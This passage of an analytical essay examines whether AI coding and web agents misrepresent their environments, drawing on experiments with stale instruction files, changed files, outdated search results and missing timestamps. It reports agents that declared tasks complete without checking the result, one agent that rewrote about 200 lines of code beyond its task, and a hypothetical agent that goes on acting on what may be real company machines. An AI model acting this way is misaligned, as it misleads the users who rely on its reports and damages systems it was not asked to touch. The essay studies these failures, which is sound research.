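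The success report was false in much the same way as the replies from faulty tools, but the agent's own command had caused it, and an accurate error message about the missing folder came with it. Most agents used that message: of the 78 runs that used pyflow's old test folder, 76 later ran real tests elsewhere. Still, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check of the repair tested nothing, which never happened with the corrected line. In 16 of 38 runs, Haiku had the shell discard error messages, so that message might never have reached its context.

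Under the correction check, this recovery counts in favour of a false representation, because the agent stopped making the error once it received contrary evidence. An agent that only followed a routine, like the wasp, would have kept running the same command. But an agent could also recover by following a simple rule, such as trying another command whenever one produces nothing useful. The agents' next steps are evidence against the simplest rules of this kind. In the pyflow and aghub runs together, 130 of the 133 agents that used an old path later reached the current one, and 98 of them first searched the project for it. Searching elsewhere makes sense for an agent that has learned the tests are not at the path given in the file.

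What the agents learned did not last beyond the session. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no run in which an agent corrected the instruction file or recommended correcting it. The closing message to the user mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of the 133 runs. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet typically discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its repair, and it mentioned this in 17 of them. In another 20, it discovered the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. The agents' job was to fix a bug, and Haiku sometimes explained that it had left other outdated lines alone because they were not part of that job. Leaving a line in place is therefore not evidence that an agent still believed it. But the next agent starts from the same false line, whereas a displaced ant keeps what it learned for its next run.

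### Changing one line

This experiment is a good dependence check because the researchers changed only the suspected source of the error. Agents used an old path in 133 of 244 runs with the stale lines and in none of the 244 runs with the corrected lines. The transcripts alone could not have established that the error depended on the stale lines, because agents mentioned the instruction file before going to the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs.

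A stricter test would change the line to name a third folder that had never existed. If agents looked there too, neither the project's layout nor anything they had learned in training could explain it. The corrected path is a weaker test because agents could have found it without the line.

In the aghub runs without a line, 20 of 80 agents still went to the old folder, although no file named it any longer. Mehtiyev and colleagues explain that these agents guessed the location from the structure of the code, because a folder called "agents" inside the program's core seemed a natural place to look. In the example of the missing file and the 20 folders, the pattern check could not rule out that the agent had a habit of starting in the usual folder. Here, agents did reach the same wrong folder in two ways, by following the outdated line or by guessing from the code's structure.

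The three versions of the file make it possible to estimate how much a single visit to an old path reveals about its cause. The relevant ratio is

P(visit | stale line) / P(visit | no line).

For pyflow's test command, the ratio is 78/80 divided by 1/80, or 78, so an agent that runs tests in the old folder has almost certainly taken the path from the instruction file. For aghub, the ratio depends on how specific the bug report was. When the report described the problem broadly, 39 of 40 agents visited the old folder with the stale line and 20 of 40 without any line, a ratio of about 2. In that case, a single visit is weak evidence that the line was responsible, even though the line clearly made visits more common. When the report named the faulty function, 16 of 40 agents visited the folder with the stale line and none without it.

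The guesses may also have been misrepresentations, arising from the agent's general expectations about code. If so, agents gave them up easily, because the corrected line prevented all of them. An agent may also look in a folder without being sure of finding anything there, since listing a folder takes one harmless call and is worth doing even if the folder has only a modest chance of existing. The visits therefore show that the line influenced where agents looked, but not how firmly they believed it. With the more precise bug reports, Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs, although the report named the module that now contained the function. This suggests that Sonnet gave the line some credence.

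Other experiments confirm that agents tend to guess when information is missing, though models differ greatly in how often they do so. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, withheld every value that a set of edits depended on. Claude Opus reported in all eight of its runs that it could not proceed. GPT-5, running in Codex CLI, never did so in eight runs and produced wrong code each time. Haiku created the missing files itself in three of its eight runs. Deleting an outdated line from an instruction file therefore removes one source of error, but the agent may then guess at the missing information, depending on the model.

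### Following a rule and reporting the conflict

An agent given a wrong path soon finds that the folder is missing, but it can follow an outdated style rule without getting an error, because code written to the old rule usually works. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted the existing code, for example by prescribing fractional amounts of money where the code counted whole cents. Agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. In a further test, agents wrote the better form in every case when the standard prescribed it, in 33 per cent of cases when there was no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse form. The researchers did not establish why agents followed the written rule over the working code.

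Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu built 40 small Python projects for *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Each had working code, tests and an instruction file that prescribed different conventions from those in the code. For instance, the code might record its messages with a logging tool while the file prescribed the simpler `print` command. An agent then had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the code's conventions and the file's. The researchers used each of the 16 kinds of choice in both directions, so that a model's own preference for logging, say, would favour the code in some projects and the file in others.

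The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four runs took place under ordinary conditions. In the other two, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all projects, had an extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency.

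| Share of choices that matched the existing code | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Both | 4.2% | 91.4% |

Without the sentence, 90.1 per cent of the choices matched the outdated file. Nearly 6 per cent matched neither the file nor the existing code.

An agent that follows the file because it has a false picture of the code should be unaware that the two disagree. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2 per cent of its choices in those runs followed the file. In one of these messages, it listed the existing modules that used logging and other older conventions, and said they went against CLAUDE.md. It described the code correctly, so a false picture of the code does not explain why it chose print.

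Xu and Wu find one cause in how models learn to rank what they read. Developers train models to follow instructions from the system and the user over anything a tool returns, because a web page or a file may contain text planted to take control of the agent. The harness delivers the instruction file in a user message and the code as tool output. The model therefore treats an outdated line in the file as an instruction and gives it priority over the code that contradicts it, which counts only as information. Claude Code also introduces the file with an emphatic note that its contents override default behaviour, but the note can't be the whole cause, since Codex CLI adds none and followed the file even more often.

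The extra sentence supports this explanation. It contained no facts about any of the 40 projects, so it could not have corrected a false picture of their code. Instead, it changed which source took precedence. The instruction never to report a value without a source also contained no facts about the environment, yet it reduced invented answers in the experiments with failed tools.

Claude Code may have noticed the conflict only when it wrote its closing message, after writing the new code with a false picture of the old. Even so, it could then have gone back and changed the new code, and by leaving it as it was, it still gave priority to the instruction file.

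It is less certain that the rank of the message explains the result. Models might prefer a rule in words to an example in code, wherever the words come from, and the extra sentence was also a rule in words. A test could put the same convention in a document that the agent has to open with a tool. Rank would be the cause if the agent then followed the code, while the preference for words would explain more if it still followed the document. The effect of rank also has limits, since Claude Code followed the outdated file less than half the time on choices about money and configuration.

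Neither explanation requires the agent to be mistaken about the code, though it could be mistaken about what the developers want. "Use print() for progress messages" is a command, so it is neither true nor false. An agent that obeys it may assume that the team still prefers print. Xu and Wu call the file stale, but they built each project with the conflict already in it. A new employee who found the same file and code might well conclude that the rule was recent and the team had not yet updated the code. The file and the code alone don't show whether the rule is outdated or new.

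### Codex CLI

The argument from the closing messages doesn't apply to Codex CLI, which mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence. In 60 runs it followed the file without mentioning the conflict. It may have detected the older convention without treating it as worth mentioning, or it may never have detected it.

The result with the extra sentence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the sentence both gave the code precedence and included a request to point out inconsistencies. That request would lead even an inattentive agent to compare the file with the code. With the sentence, Codex CLI reported the conflicts it found in all 80 runs. Testing two shorter sentences separately, one that only settled the precedence and one that only requested a report, would show whether it had previously overlooked the conflict. It would also help to ask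 the agent, just before it wrote the new code, which convention the existing modules used.

In the other 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote the existing code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines from nine files. It could hardly have replaced one convention with another throughout a project without detecting the first, so these runs seem to show it following the file rather than missing what was in the code.

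The rewriting may have involved a different mistake. After each run, Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewritten code. In one of these runs, the agent had replaced a named list of columns with plain strings, as AGENTS.md prescribed, and the tests could no longer find the list. The agent may have wrongly assumed that nothing else depended on the list, or it may have known that the tests did and considered changing them part of the job. To tell which, one would have to see what the agent did with the tests before Xu and Wu replaced them.

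### Files that change after the agent has read them

An agent can also make mistakes about a file it has read for itself if the file changes afterwards. The shop whose free-shipping threshold fell from 100 to 50 was one example. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of error with 40 questions, each with an answer spread over several documents. Before the agent started, they altered a fact in one of the documents, such as a date or a name. They restored the original as soon as the agent had read the altered passage, so the agent's context contained an outdated statement. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

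| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Agent received a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent had to look at the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software updated or removed the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| (No alteration at any point) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

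The last row shows that the models could answer all the questions when nothing was altered, so the alteration caused the errors. Many of GLM's wrong answers also repeated the altered fact, as the pattern check requires. Some agents answered correctly without any notice, perhaps because they reread the document, or because they knew the answer from training, since the questions came from a public collection.

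The notice was a weak form of correction because it showed that a file had changed but not how. GLM was right in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread a file after the notice, and in only 6 of the 22 in which it did not. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of rereading, because the agents chose whether to reread, and in 14 of the 22 runs the notice arrived only once the agent was already trying to answer. Even so, an agent that learns its reading is out of date and then repeats it has made little use of the notice. Correction worked better when the harness repaired the text itself, which required nothing of the agent.

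Writing to a changed file can do more damage than answering a question about it, because the old text may overwrite someone else's work. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examines how three command-line agents handle this. Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected a write based on an outdated version of the file, while the corresponding tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the other person's change. A command sent directly to the shell overwrote the change under all three agents.

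With real models making the decisions, however, the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs. The models either read the file again first or only added text to the end of it. A record of 99 out of 99 still leaves room for occasional losses. If the true rate of loss were 3 per cent, the probability of seeing none in 99 independent runs would be

0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05,

so a rate somewhat below that is quite compatible with the result, and would be enough to produce complaints like those on the Cursor forum. But it does suggest that agents are less likely to rely on an old reading when they are about to write than when they only have to answer. They may treat the old reading as uncertain, or they may have a habit of opening a file before they change it, which would protect the file equally well without any estimate of whether it had changed.

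Harness rules can enforce the habit of checking a file before editing it. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* accepts an edit to an existing file only if the agent has read the whole file. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which several agents work on the same project and each file has a version number that goes up with every change. An agent has to state which version it is editing. If that version is out of date, the system refuses the edit and returns the current text with a list of the changes since the agent last read the file.

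These refusals protect files, and they could also serve as evidence of how agents represent them. Each refusal occurs when an agent tries to edit a file that has changed since the agent read it, and the reply contains the evidence that the correction check requires. If the agent's next attempt leaves out the old line, the new text has corrected the agent. Some refusals would be false alarms, because a change anywhere in the file triggers the rule, even in a part that the agent's edit doesn't touch.

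### Mixtures of old and new code

Many coding agents query a search service instead of reading every file themselves. The service keeps an index of the project and can return a function with a list of the places that call it. After an edit, the service has to update the index, and some parts may be ready before others.

*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) describes how a service that supplies code to an agent can mix two versions of a project. Suppose one function calls another, and someone renames the second function and updates the call. If the service reads the code from the files but takes the list of calls from an index that has not yet been updated, it may return code that uses the new name and a list that uses the old one. Each part is accurate for one version of the project, but together they describe what Shi calls "a state that never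 existed".

How often this happens depends heavily on the service. Shi made 150 edits to a project and queried his own index, Codetrip, immediately after each one. An early design returned one mixture and one answer that was invalid for another reason. The mixture appeared less than a thousandth of a second after the edit, and the index had caught up within about three quarters of a second. A design that answers only from one complete version returned no invalid answers after another 150 edits. Two services by other developers returned a mixture in all 30 trials of the renaming example. One was still updating its index automatically, and the other updates only on request and had not yet received one.

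Waiting for an index to finish updating does not guarantee that it is correct. In *CodeNib*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an index that repairs itself after each change with one rebuilt from scratch. On 24 changes set aside for testing, the repair always finished without an error, but the result matched the rebuilt index in only 13.

Unlike an outdated file, a mixture was never accurate, which matters for the idea of misrepresentation. The hiker's old map was right about the valley before the flood. A map that combined the river's new course with the bridge's old position would be wrong about the valley at every date. An agent that relied on a mixture would likewise have a picture of the project that was never true, rather than one that was out of date.

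That makes a mixture useful for the pattern check. An agent with an entirely old view of the renamed function would write new calls under the old name, while one with an entirely new view would use the new name and leave the existing call alone. Only a mixture gives the agent a reason to "repair" a call that already works, or to restore a function under its old name because the list shows something still calling it. Shi tested only the search services, not the agents that use them, so we don't yet know whether agents make these repairs. An agent can also get such a mixture without an index, if it reads the calling function after the renaming while its context still holds the old version of the renamed function.

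## Outdated web pages, old readings and false starting assumptions

A harness can easily check whether a file has changed since an agent read it, because rereading the file takes almost no time or computation. This is harder with a share price, a hotel room or a web page, so the agent often has to decide whether an earlier reading is still accurate. To decide well, it needs to know how old the reading is.

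Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this decision with a dataset called TicToc. It covers 76 scenarios, from published regulations, which rarely change, to stock markets, which change within seconds. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up or made a booking, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it still held. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, a medium and a long pause before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should check again or answer at once. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed. The judges chose checking again in 1,112 of these and answering at once in the other 1,904.

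They scored each model by averaging its success on the two kinds of case. If *h* is how often the agent checks when it should, and *f* is how often it checks when it need not, then

score = ½ × (h + (1 − f)) = ½ + (h − f) / 2.

An agent that always checks, never checks or tosses a coin to decide scores 50 per cent. The best of the 18 models scored just above 55 per cent when the messages had no timestamps. When every message had one, no model scored above 65 per cent. Under the scoring formula, 55 per cent means the agent checked only 10 percentage points more often when it should have than when it didn't need to, and 65 per cent means it did so 30 points more often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

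The low scores without timestamps are no surprise. If something changes at random moments, once every *m* hours on average, the probability that a reading is still true after *t* hours is

P(still true) = e^(−t/m).

If a hotel's available rooms change every six hours on average, a reading has an 85 per cent chance of still holding after one hour and a 2 per cent chance after a day. An agent can roughly estimate *m*, the average time between changes, from its training, which covers both fast-changing facts such as room availability and stable ones such as the radius of the Earth. But without timestamps it cannot know *t*, the time since the reading. The context is the same in all three versions of a conversation, so the agent cannot adapt its choice to the length of the pause.

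### A habit of checking

Timestamps supply the missing *t*, so an agent that used them properly would check more often after long pauses and less often after short ones, but most models checked more often after both. For example, if an agent went from checking after 30 per cent of long pauses and 20 per cent of short ones to checking after 50 and 40 per cent, its score would stay at 55 per cent.

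Models also checked more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may use the number of turns as a rough sign of a reading's age. If so, as with the bacterium's magnets, it is unclear whether the state that guides them misrepresents the time or correctly represents the number of turns.

These errors look more like a general habit than the result of one false reading, which would produce errors tied to specific content. An unnecessary check can also occur without a false reading. The models differed in how readily they checked overall. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B checked in nearly every case, while the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly answered directly. Training several small models on some of the scenarios greatly raised their scores on the others, which also suggests a habit. The models could hardly have learned facts about scenarios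 they had not seen, but they could have learned when to check. A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect.

TicToc records only whether the agent tried to check, so it cannot rule out that individual errors also came from a false reading. An agent that repeats yesterday's share price may well take it to be today's. The dependence check would be to change yesterday's price in the context and see whether the answer changes to match. The pause would have to be long enough for the actual price to have changed.

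The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models suggests they rarely took time into account. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the texts contained a timestamp, and between 9 and 16 per cent contained any time-related word. But a model's written reasoning is only a rough guide to what it does next. In a quarter of all cases, the version with 1.7 billion parameters concluded that it should answer directly and then called a tool anyway, which accounted for 61 per cent of its unnecessary checks. This mismatch was rare in the three largest versions, at about 2 per cent.

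According to Cheng and colleagues, agents assume by default that their surroundings stay the same. "Assume" may be too strong for an agent without timestamps. It receives the same text whether two minutes or two days have passed since a reading, so nothing inside it can vary with the length of the pause or carry information about it. Harding and Yetman both require a representation to carry information about what it represents. So although the agent may misrepresent the price, there is no good reason to say that it misrepresents how much time has passed.

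One could object that a state can be wrong in the same way every time, as Mendelovici argues, so the agent might have a fixed representation that no time has passed. If so, this error should affect its other conclusions too. It should assume that a parcel sent just before the last message is still on its way, and that a shop that was open then is still open. If the agent has no view about how much time has passed, it might just as well ask what time it is.

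### Keeping to a plan

In TicToc, the agent gets no sign that anything has changed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do get such signs, usually because an action suddenly fails. Each of its 227 tasks takes place in a simulated environment that changes by itself during the task. For instance, an agent may have to deliver insulin to a clinic that shortens its opening hours after the van has left. In 197 of the tasks, the agent can still reach the goal with a new plan. In the other 30 it can't, and should tell the user so. Software checks the final state of the environment in the first group, and a language model judges the replies in the second. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each completed.

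| Model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Even the best model failed almost two thirds of the tasks. The changes do not explain all of these failures, since agents also fail when nothing changes. However, all four models that the researchers tested on a version without changes did better on it. Hui and colleagues describe three recurring patterns in the failures but do not report how common each one was.

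In the first, which they call stale-state execution, an agent keeps acting on a state of the world that no longer exists. In their example, an agent had to make sure that a field would be watered starting at seven in the morning. It looked up the watering schedule, and the tool returned a message that there was no such schedule. The agent then tried more than 20 other names for it, with the same result each time. These guesses make sense if there is a schedule to find, so they fit quite well with the agent falsely representing that one existed. But nothing the agent had read indicated that there was a schedule, so this was a false starting assumption rather than an old reading. Alternatively, the agent may just have had a habit of repeating failed calls with small changes. When it gave up, it didn't create a schedule, although that was the obvious step for an agent that had concluded there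 was none.

In the second pattern, agents misread the cause of a failure. An agent was booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule barred the passenger from changing planes there. The booking tool returned a message that the passenger was not eligible for the route. The agent tried again with the passenger's number written in other ways. Then it found that the flight was still available and tried once more, as if the fault had been temporary. Finally, it chose a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

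The changes the agent made between attempts are some evidence of what it thought was wrong. Rewriting the number would help if the format were at fault, and waiting for a fault to pass would help if the flight were still on sale. The agent dropped the first explanation for another after several failures, so it was not stuck in one routine like Wooldridge's wasp. It may have moved from one false belief to another. Or it may have tried common remedies in turn, as people do with a printer that won't print, without believing that any particular one was the answer.

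In the third pattern, an agent adapts to the change but doesn't verify the result. A clinic needed 500 doses of vaccine, and a fault at the first warehouse made its stock unusable. The agent read that a second warehouse had 320 doses, reserved exactly that many, sent them and reported that the task was complete. It never checked a third warehouse, which had 200. Asking the agent how many doses the clinic would receive could have helped explain the error. An answer of 500 would suggest that it had a false picture of the delivery, while an answer of 320 would mean that its picture was correct but it had failed to compare the amount with the 500 doses needed.

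Hui and colleagues also trained a small model on records of successful runs, after another model had edited out blind retries and added checks of the new state. Together with further training by trial and error, this raised its overall result from 10.6 to 27.2 per cent, about as good as some much larger models. Training in when to look again can therefore prevent some failures without supplying any facts about the test environments, just as it did in TicToc. The improvement is less broad than it looks, though. The small model went from 10.0 to 64.4 per cent on the impossible tasks, which make up 30 of the 227, so they contributed

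(30 / 227) × 54.4 ≈ 7.2

of the 16.6 points gained. A large part of what the model learned was to say that a task could not be done.

Newer models still sometimes rely on old readings. In *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 controlled simulated robot arms to build with LEGO bricks. In one case, a pair of bricks slid by about 21 millimetres, and GPT-6 Astra treated this as minor settling and used the previous coordinates for its next step. In another, the supporting bricks had moved by about 7 centimetres, and Opus 5 declared that it had recovered but went on planning with the old location. Coordinates suit the pattern check because an arm is unlikely to reach by chance for the exact place where a brick used to be. But GPT-6 Astra had noticed the movement, so it seems to have misrepresented how much the movement mattered rather than whether the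 bricks had moved. The researchers looked at only about ten such cases for each model, too few to establish how often this happens.

### Old and new pages in one search

Web searches often return old pages along with new ones. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March, and the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's own site.

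The study used 225 facts of this kind, all of which had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. In the controlled part, Luna and six configurations of other models received the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current value. Each result had a snippet, a short extract from the page, and the models could open the pages.

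When the models answered plain questions, they were right 86 to 95 per cent of the time. Across all question types, 6.4 per cent of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3 per cent of those that cited a page the model had opened. The rate was much higher for sport, where a fifth of the snippet-only answers from models other than Luna were outdated. At least one snippet contained the athlete's old club for 70 per cent of the sports facts, and at least one contained the new club for 72 per cent.

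These figures do not show that opening a page prevents the error, because the models chose when to open one, and the weakest model opened the fewest. Walters and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the models judged claims about 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026. Each claim named the athlete's old club. The table shows how often the models accepted these claims, excluding runs in which a model returned nothing.

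| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma accepted half of the outdated claims when it relied only on its training, and none when it had the current page. By the correction check, this is strong evidence that a false representation caused the errors, because the page contained exactly the fact that Gemma lacked. Gemma also failed 14 times when it had search results, each time without having opened a page.

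Qwen, by contrast, accepted only one claim without any evidence and 16 with search results, so the search results seem to have caused most of its errors. The transfers took place after its training, so its low number without evidence doesn't mean that it knew about them. It may often have replied that it was unable to verify a claim, which the models were allowed to do, or rejected claims for lack of support. Its 8 errors with the current page may also have come from the evidence, as a player's page usually names former clubs too.

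In these cases, training, the claim itself and an outdated page all give the same old value, so any of them could be the agent's source. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the snippets to name a club the player never played for. Only an agent that relies on the snippets should then repeat that club's name.

### Dates and competing sources

The date of a page should help an agent choose between two conflicting values. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three models fixed sets of dated pages for 144 questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 per cent of the questions correctly when it had only the pages needed for the answer, and 64.6 per cent when the researchers added outdated pages. Accuracy fell by 6.3 and 7.5 percentage points for the other two models. Neither adding more outdated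 pages nor moving the correct page made a significant difference.

The models seem to have used the pages' dates to limit the errors that outdated pages caused. When the researchers swapped the dates of the current and outdated pages but left the text alone, accuracy fell by a further 7.3 points. This dependence check shows that the models' choice of which page was current followed the date. Calling this a fault would be unfair, since a careful person with the same pages would also believe the one that appeared to be newer.

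A preference for new pages causes errors when the newest page answers a slightly different question. In one example, about Album of the Year wins, an outdated page gave a tie between two people with four each. A page from 2026 correctly named Taylor Swift as the artist with the most, but this answer applies only to artists. When Hu and colleagues mixed recent pages like this with outdated ones, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell to 55.6 per cent. Such errors come from misunderstanding what an accurate, correctly dated page is about, rather than from an old reading.

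An agent can give an old value even when the text marks it as outdated. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a test with 130 questions about current values. The model gave an outdated answer in 0.8 per cent of cases when the context contained only the current value, and in 14.6 per cent when the context stated that the value "was A; is now B". The longer statement is true and gives the same current value, so the error must arise in the model's processing of the text. The model may have come to represent A as the current value, or the mere presence of A in the context may have made it a more likely answer.

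Walters and colleagues studied what happens inside models in such cases using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into scores for possible next words, and a newer variant of it. Their prompt stated that a player was at his old club, and one version also contained his current Wikipedia page. When qwen3-8b gave the wrong answer, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

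A high score for a club's name shows only that the name is becoming a likely next word, not that Qwen "knew" the right club and then said the wrong one. The page mentions the new club, and that alone could raise its score, whether or not the model represents the player as being there. Walters and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the answer changed, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

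Another of their results suggests that some outdated answers have little to do with what the model takes to be true. In one type of task, the models had to find the single outdated statement in a list about a person. When the researchers repeated the whole prompt after each page a model opened, 41 of 157 failures became correct answers, even though the repeated prompt contained no new evidence about the person. In those cases, the models probably had the information they needed but had lost track of the task.

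Outdated text can be worse than none. *HoH* (2025), an earlier test of models that answer from retrieved passages, found that models with only outdated passages often gave confident wrong answers. With no relevant passages, they were seldom right, but they were usually uncertain and did less harm. An agent that merely lacked information should behave the same way in both situations.

### Old copies and old notes

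Sometimes an agent sees only the old version of a web page. Search services keep copies of pages, and the agent cannot tell whether it has received a copy or the page itself. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four such services on about 90 public pages. The researchers asked each service about a page, which gave it a copy, and asked again 20 minutes later. At the same time as the second question, they also asked about the page through an altered address that forced the service to fetch it again. With Anthropic's service, 20 pages were outdated through the original address, compared with 3 errors through the altered one. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 tries. For the other three services, the researchers could not tell whether old copies caused errors.

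An agent's own notes can cause the same trouble. Some agents save facts in a memory store and later search it for notes whose wording resembles the question. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store in which one note lists a service's port as 8000 and a later note lists it as 8080. Both are about equally similar to a question about the port, so similarity can't be used to tell which is current, or even that they conflict. Changing a single number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so on average a contradiction looks more like the original note than a restatement does. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, and the search returned the outdated version 53 per cent of the time.

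The search software only compares wordings, so we can explain why it returned the old note without assuming it has a false picture of the world. An agent that receives only the old note may form a false picture from it, as it may from any false tool result. A test that counts only wrong answers can't distinguish this agent's errors from those of an agent that saw both notes and chose the old one.

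### A wrong date or a wrong premise

Walters and colleagues put the date in every prompt. A model that receives no date has to estimate it from its training, which ended months or years before. Suppose such a model says it is still 2024 and dismisses the user's news from 2025 as invented. It may represent the year as 2024, or it may have learned to reject surprising claims from users whatever the year. If it accepts the date after getting access to web search, both explanations remain possible, because it may give web pages more weight than users' claims. The spread check would be more useful, because a model that represented the year as 2024 should also have been wrong about people's ages and which tickets had expired, and it should correct all of these errors together.

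A more precise experiment deliberately gives a model the wrong time. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) fed the number of seconds since some event directly into the internal layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, so the time never appeared in the text. They then trained the model to choose an action by combining this number with a written description of the situation. For example, if a saved result is good for 60 seconds, the model should use it after 20 seconds and fetch a new one after 90.

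The model chose correctly in 93.1 per cent of cases with the right number, 55.1 per cent without one, and 33.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the numbers between questions. After the shuffling, its choices largely fitted the wrong time it had received. A false representation of the time should produce this pattern. If the number had only added noise, the model should not have done so much worse than with no number, and its errors should not have matched the time it was given. Unlike the agents in TicToc that had no timestamps, this model has an internal state that varies with the time, so it can have the time wrong.

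The model cannot measure time or detect that the number is false. It was also trained specifically to use the number. When tested on problems about when a usage limit resets, a kind the training had not included, it was right only about half the time. Its representation of time, if that is the right word, seems to guide a fairly narrow range of actions.

A change of date can affect a model's answers even where the date is irrelevant. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the date in the system prompt, using tasks that test whether a model follows instructions about the form of a text. When two answers to the same task differed, another model preferred one of them in 61 to 73 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model had written them. The dependence check therefore has to show that an answer changes in the way expected from the new date, as it did in the experiment with shuffled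 times, and not just that it changes.

A false premise about the kind of system an agent is working on could do more harm than a wrong date. Suppose developers tell an agent that all the computers it can reach are part of a simulated test, but a set-up mistake has connected it to a company's real machines. The agent might represent the machines as simulated, represent them as real but put its assigned task first, or never represent them as either. It could act the same way in all three cases, but it would have misrepresented the machines only in the first.

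To find out, the developers could rebuild the situation in a test that really was isolated, and vary only the sentence about the simulation. They could also add signs that the machines were real, such as customer names. If the agent wrote that the machines appeared to be real and carried on, misrepresenting its environment would not explain its behaviour. Misrepresentation also did not explain why Claude Code followed an outdated style rule after describing the code correctly.

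An agent that carried on without remarking on the signs would be harder to judge. Realistic tests contain made-up customers too, so such signs may be weak evidence for an agent that expects realistic tests. Say that it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the machines are simulated, and then sees something that is ten times as likely on a real machine. The odds become

99 : (1 × 10),

which still leaves a probability of 91 per cent that the machines are simulated. The agent would not be following a fixed routine if it kept to that view after such a sign. But with a 9 per cent chance of damaging real machines, carrying on would still be a mistake, like moving files without checking that their new folder exists.

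## Two experiments that measure what an agent takes to be true

An agent that searches a missing folder or repeats yesterday's share price acts as if it were wrong about its environment, but there is usually another possible explanation. In 2026, two research groups tried to measure what agents take to be true separately from how they act. One group questioned agents around the time they made a mistake, and the other decoded agents' activations.

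### The knife on the countertop

*Seeing Isn't Believing*, published in April 2026, tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described to them only in text. An agent receives a goal, such as putting a clean apple in the fridge, and gives commands like "go to", "open" and "take". After each command, the program describes what the agent now sees. In the researchers' opening example, the description includes a knife on a countertop, but the agent's next thought is that it still needs to find a knife, and it looks elsewhere. The researchers call this observational neglect and report that it was the most common failure in unsuccessful runs.

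The description of the countertop is accurate and up to date, so the error must arise somewhere between the text and the action. To find out where, the researchers stopped runs at chosen moments and added a yes-or-no question to the context, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. If *h* is the history of the run, *q* the question and *L* the score, the model's leaning is

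s = L(yes | h, q) − L(no | h, q).

A model may lean towards "yes" on a certain question whatever has happened in the run. The researchers therefore asked the same question without the history, which gave them a second difference, *b*, and subtracted it. Finally, they multiplied the result by *y*, which is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no":

A = y × (s − b).

*A* is positive when the history has moved the model towards the truth and negative when it has moved the model away from it. The researchers used the size of *A* as a rough measure of confidence.

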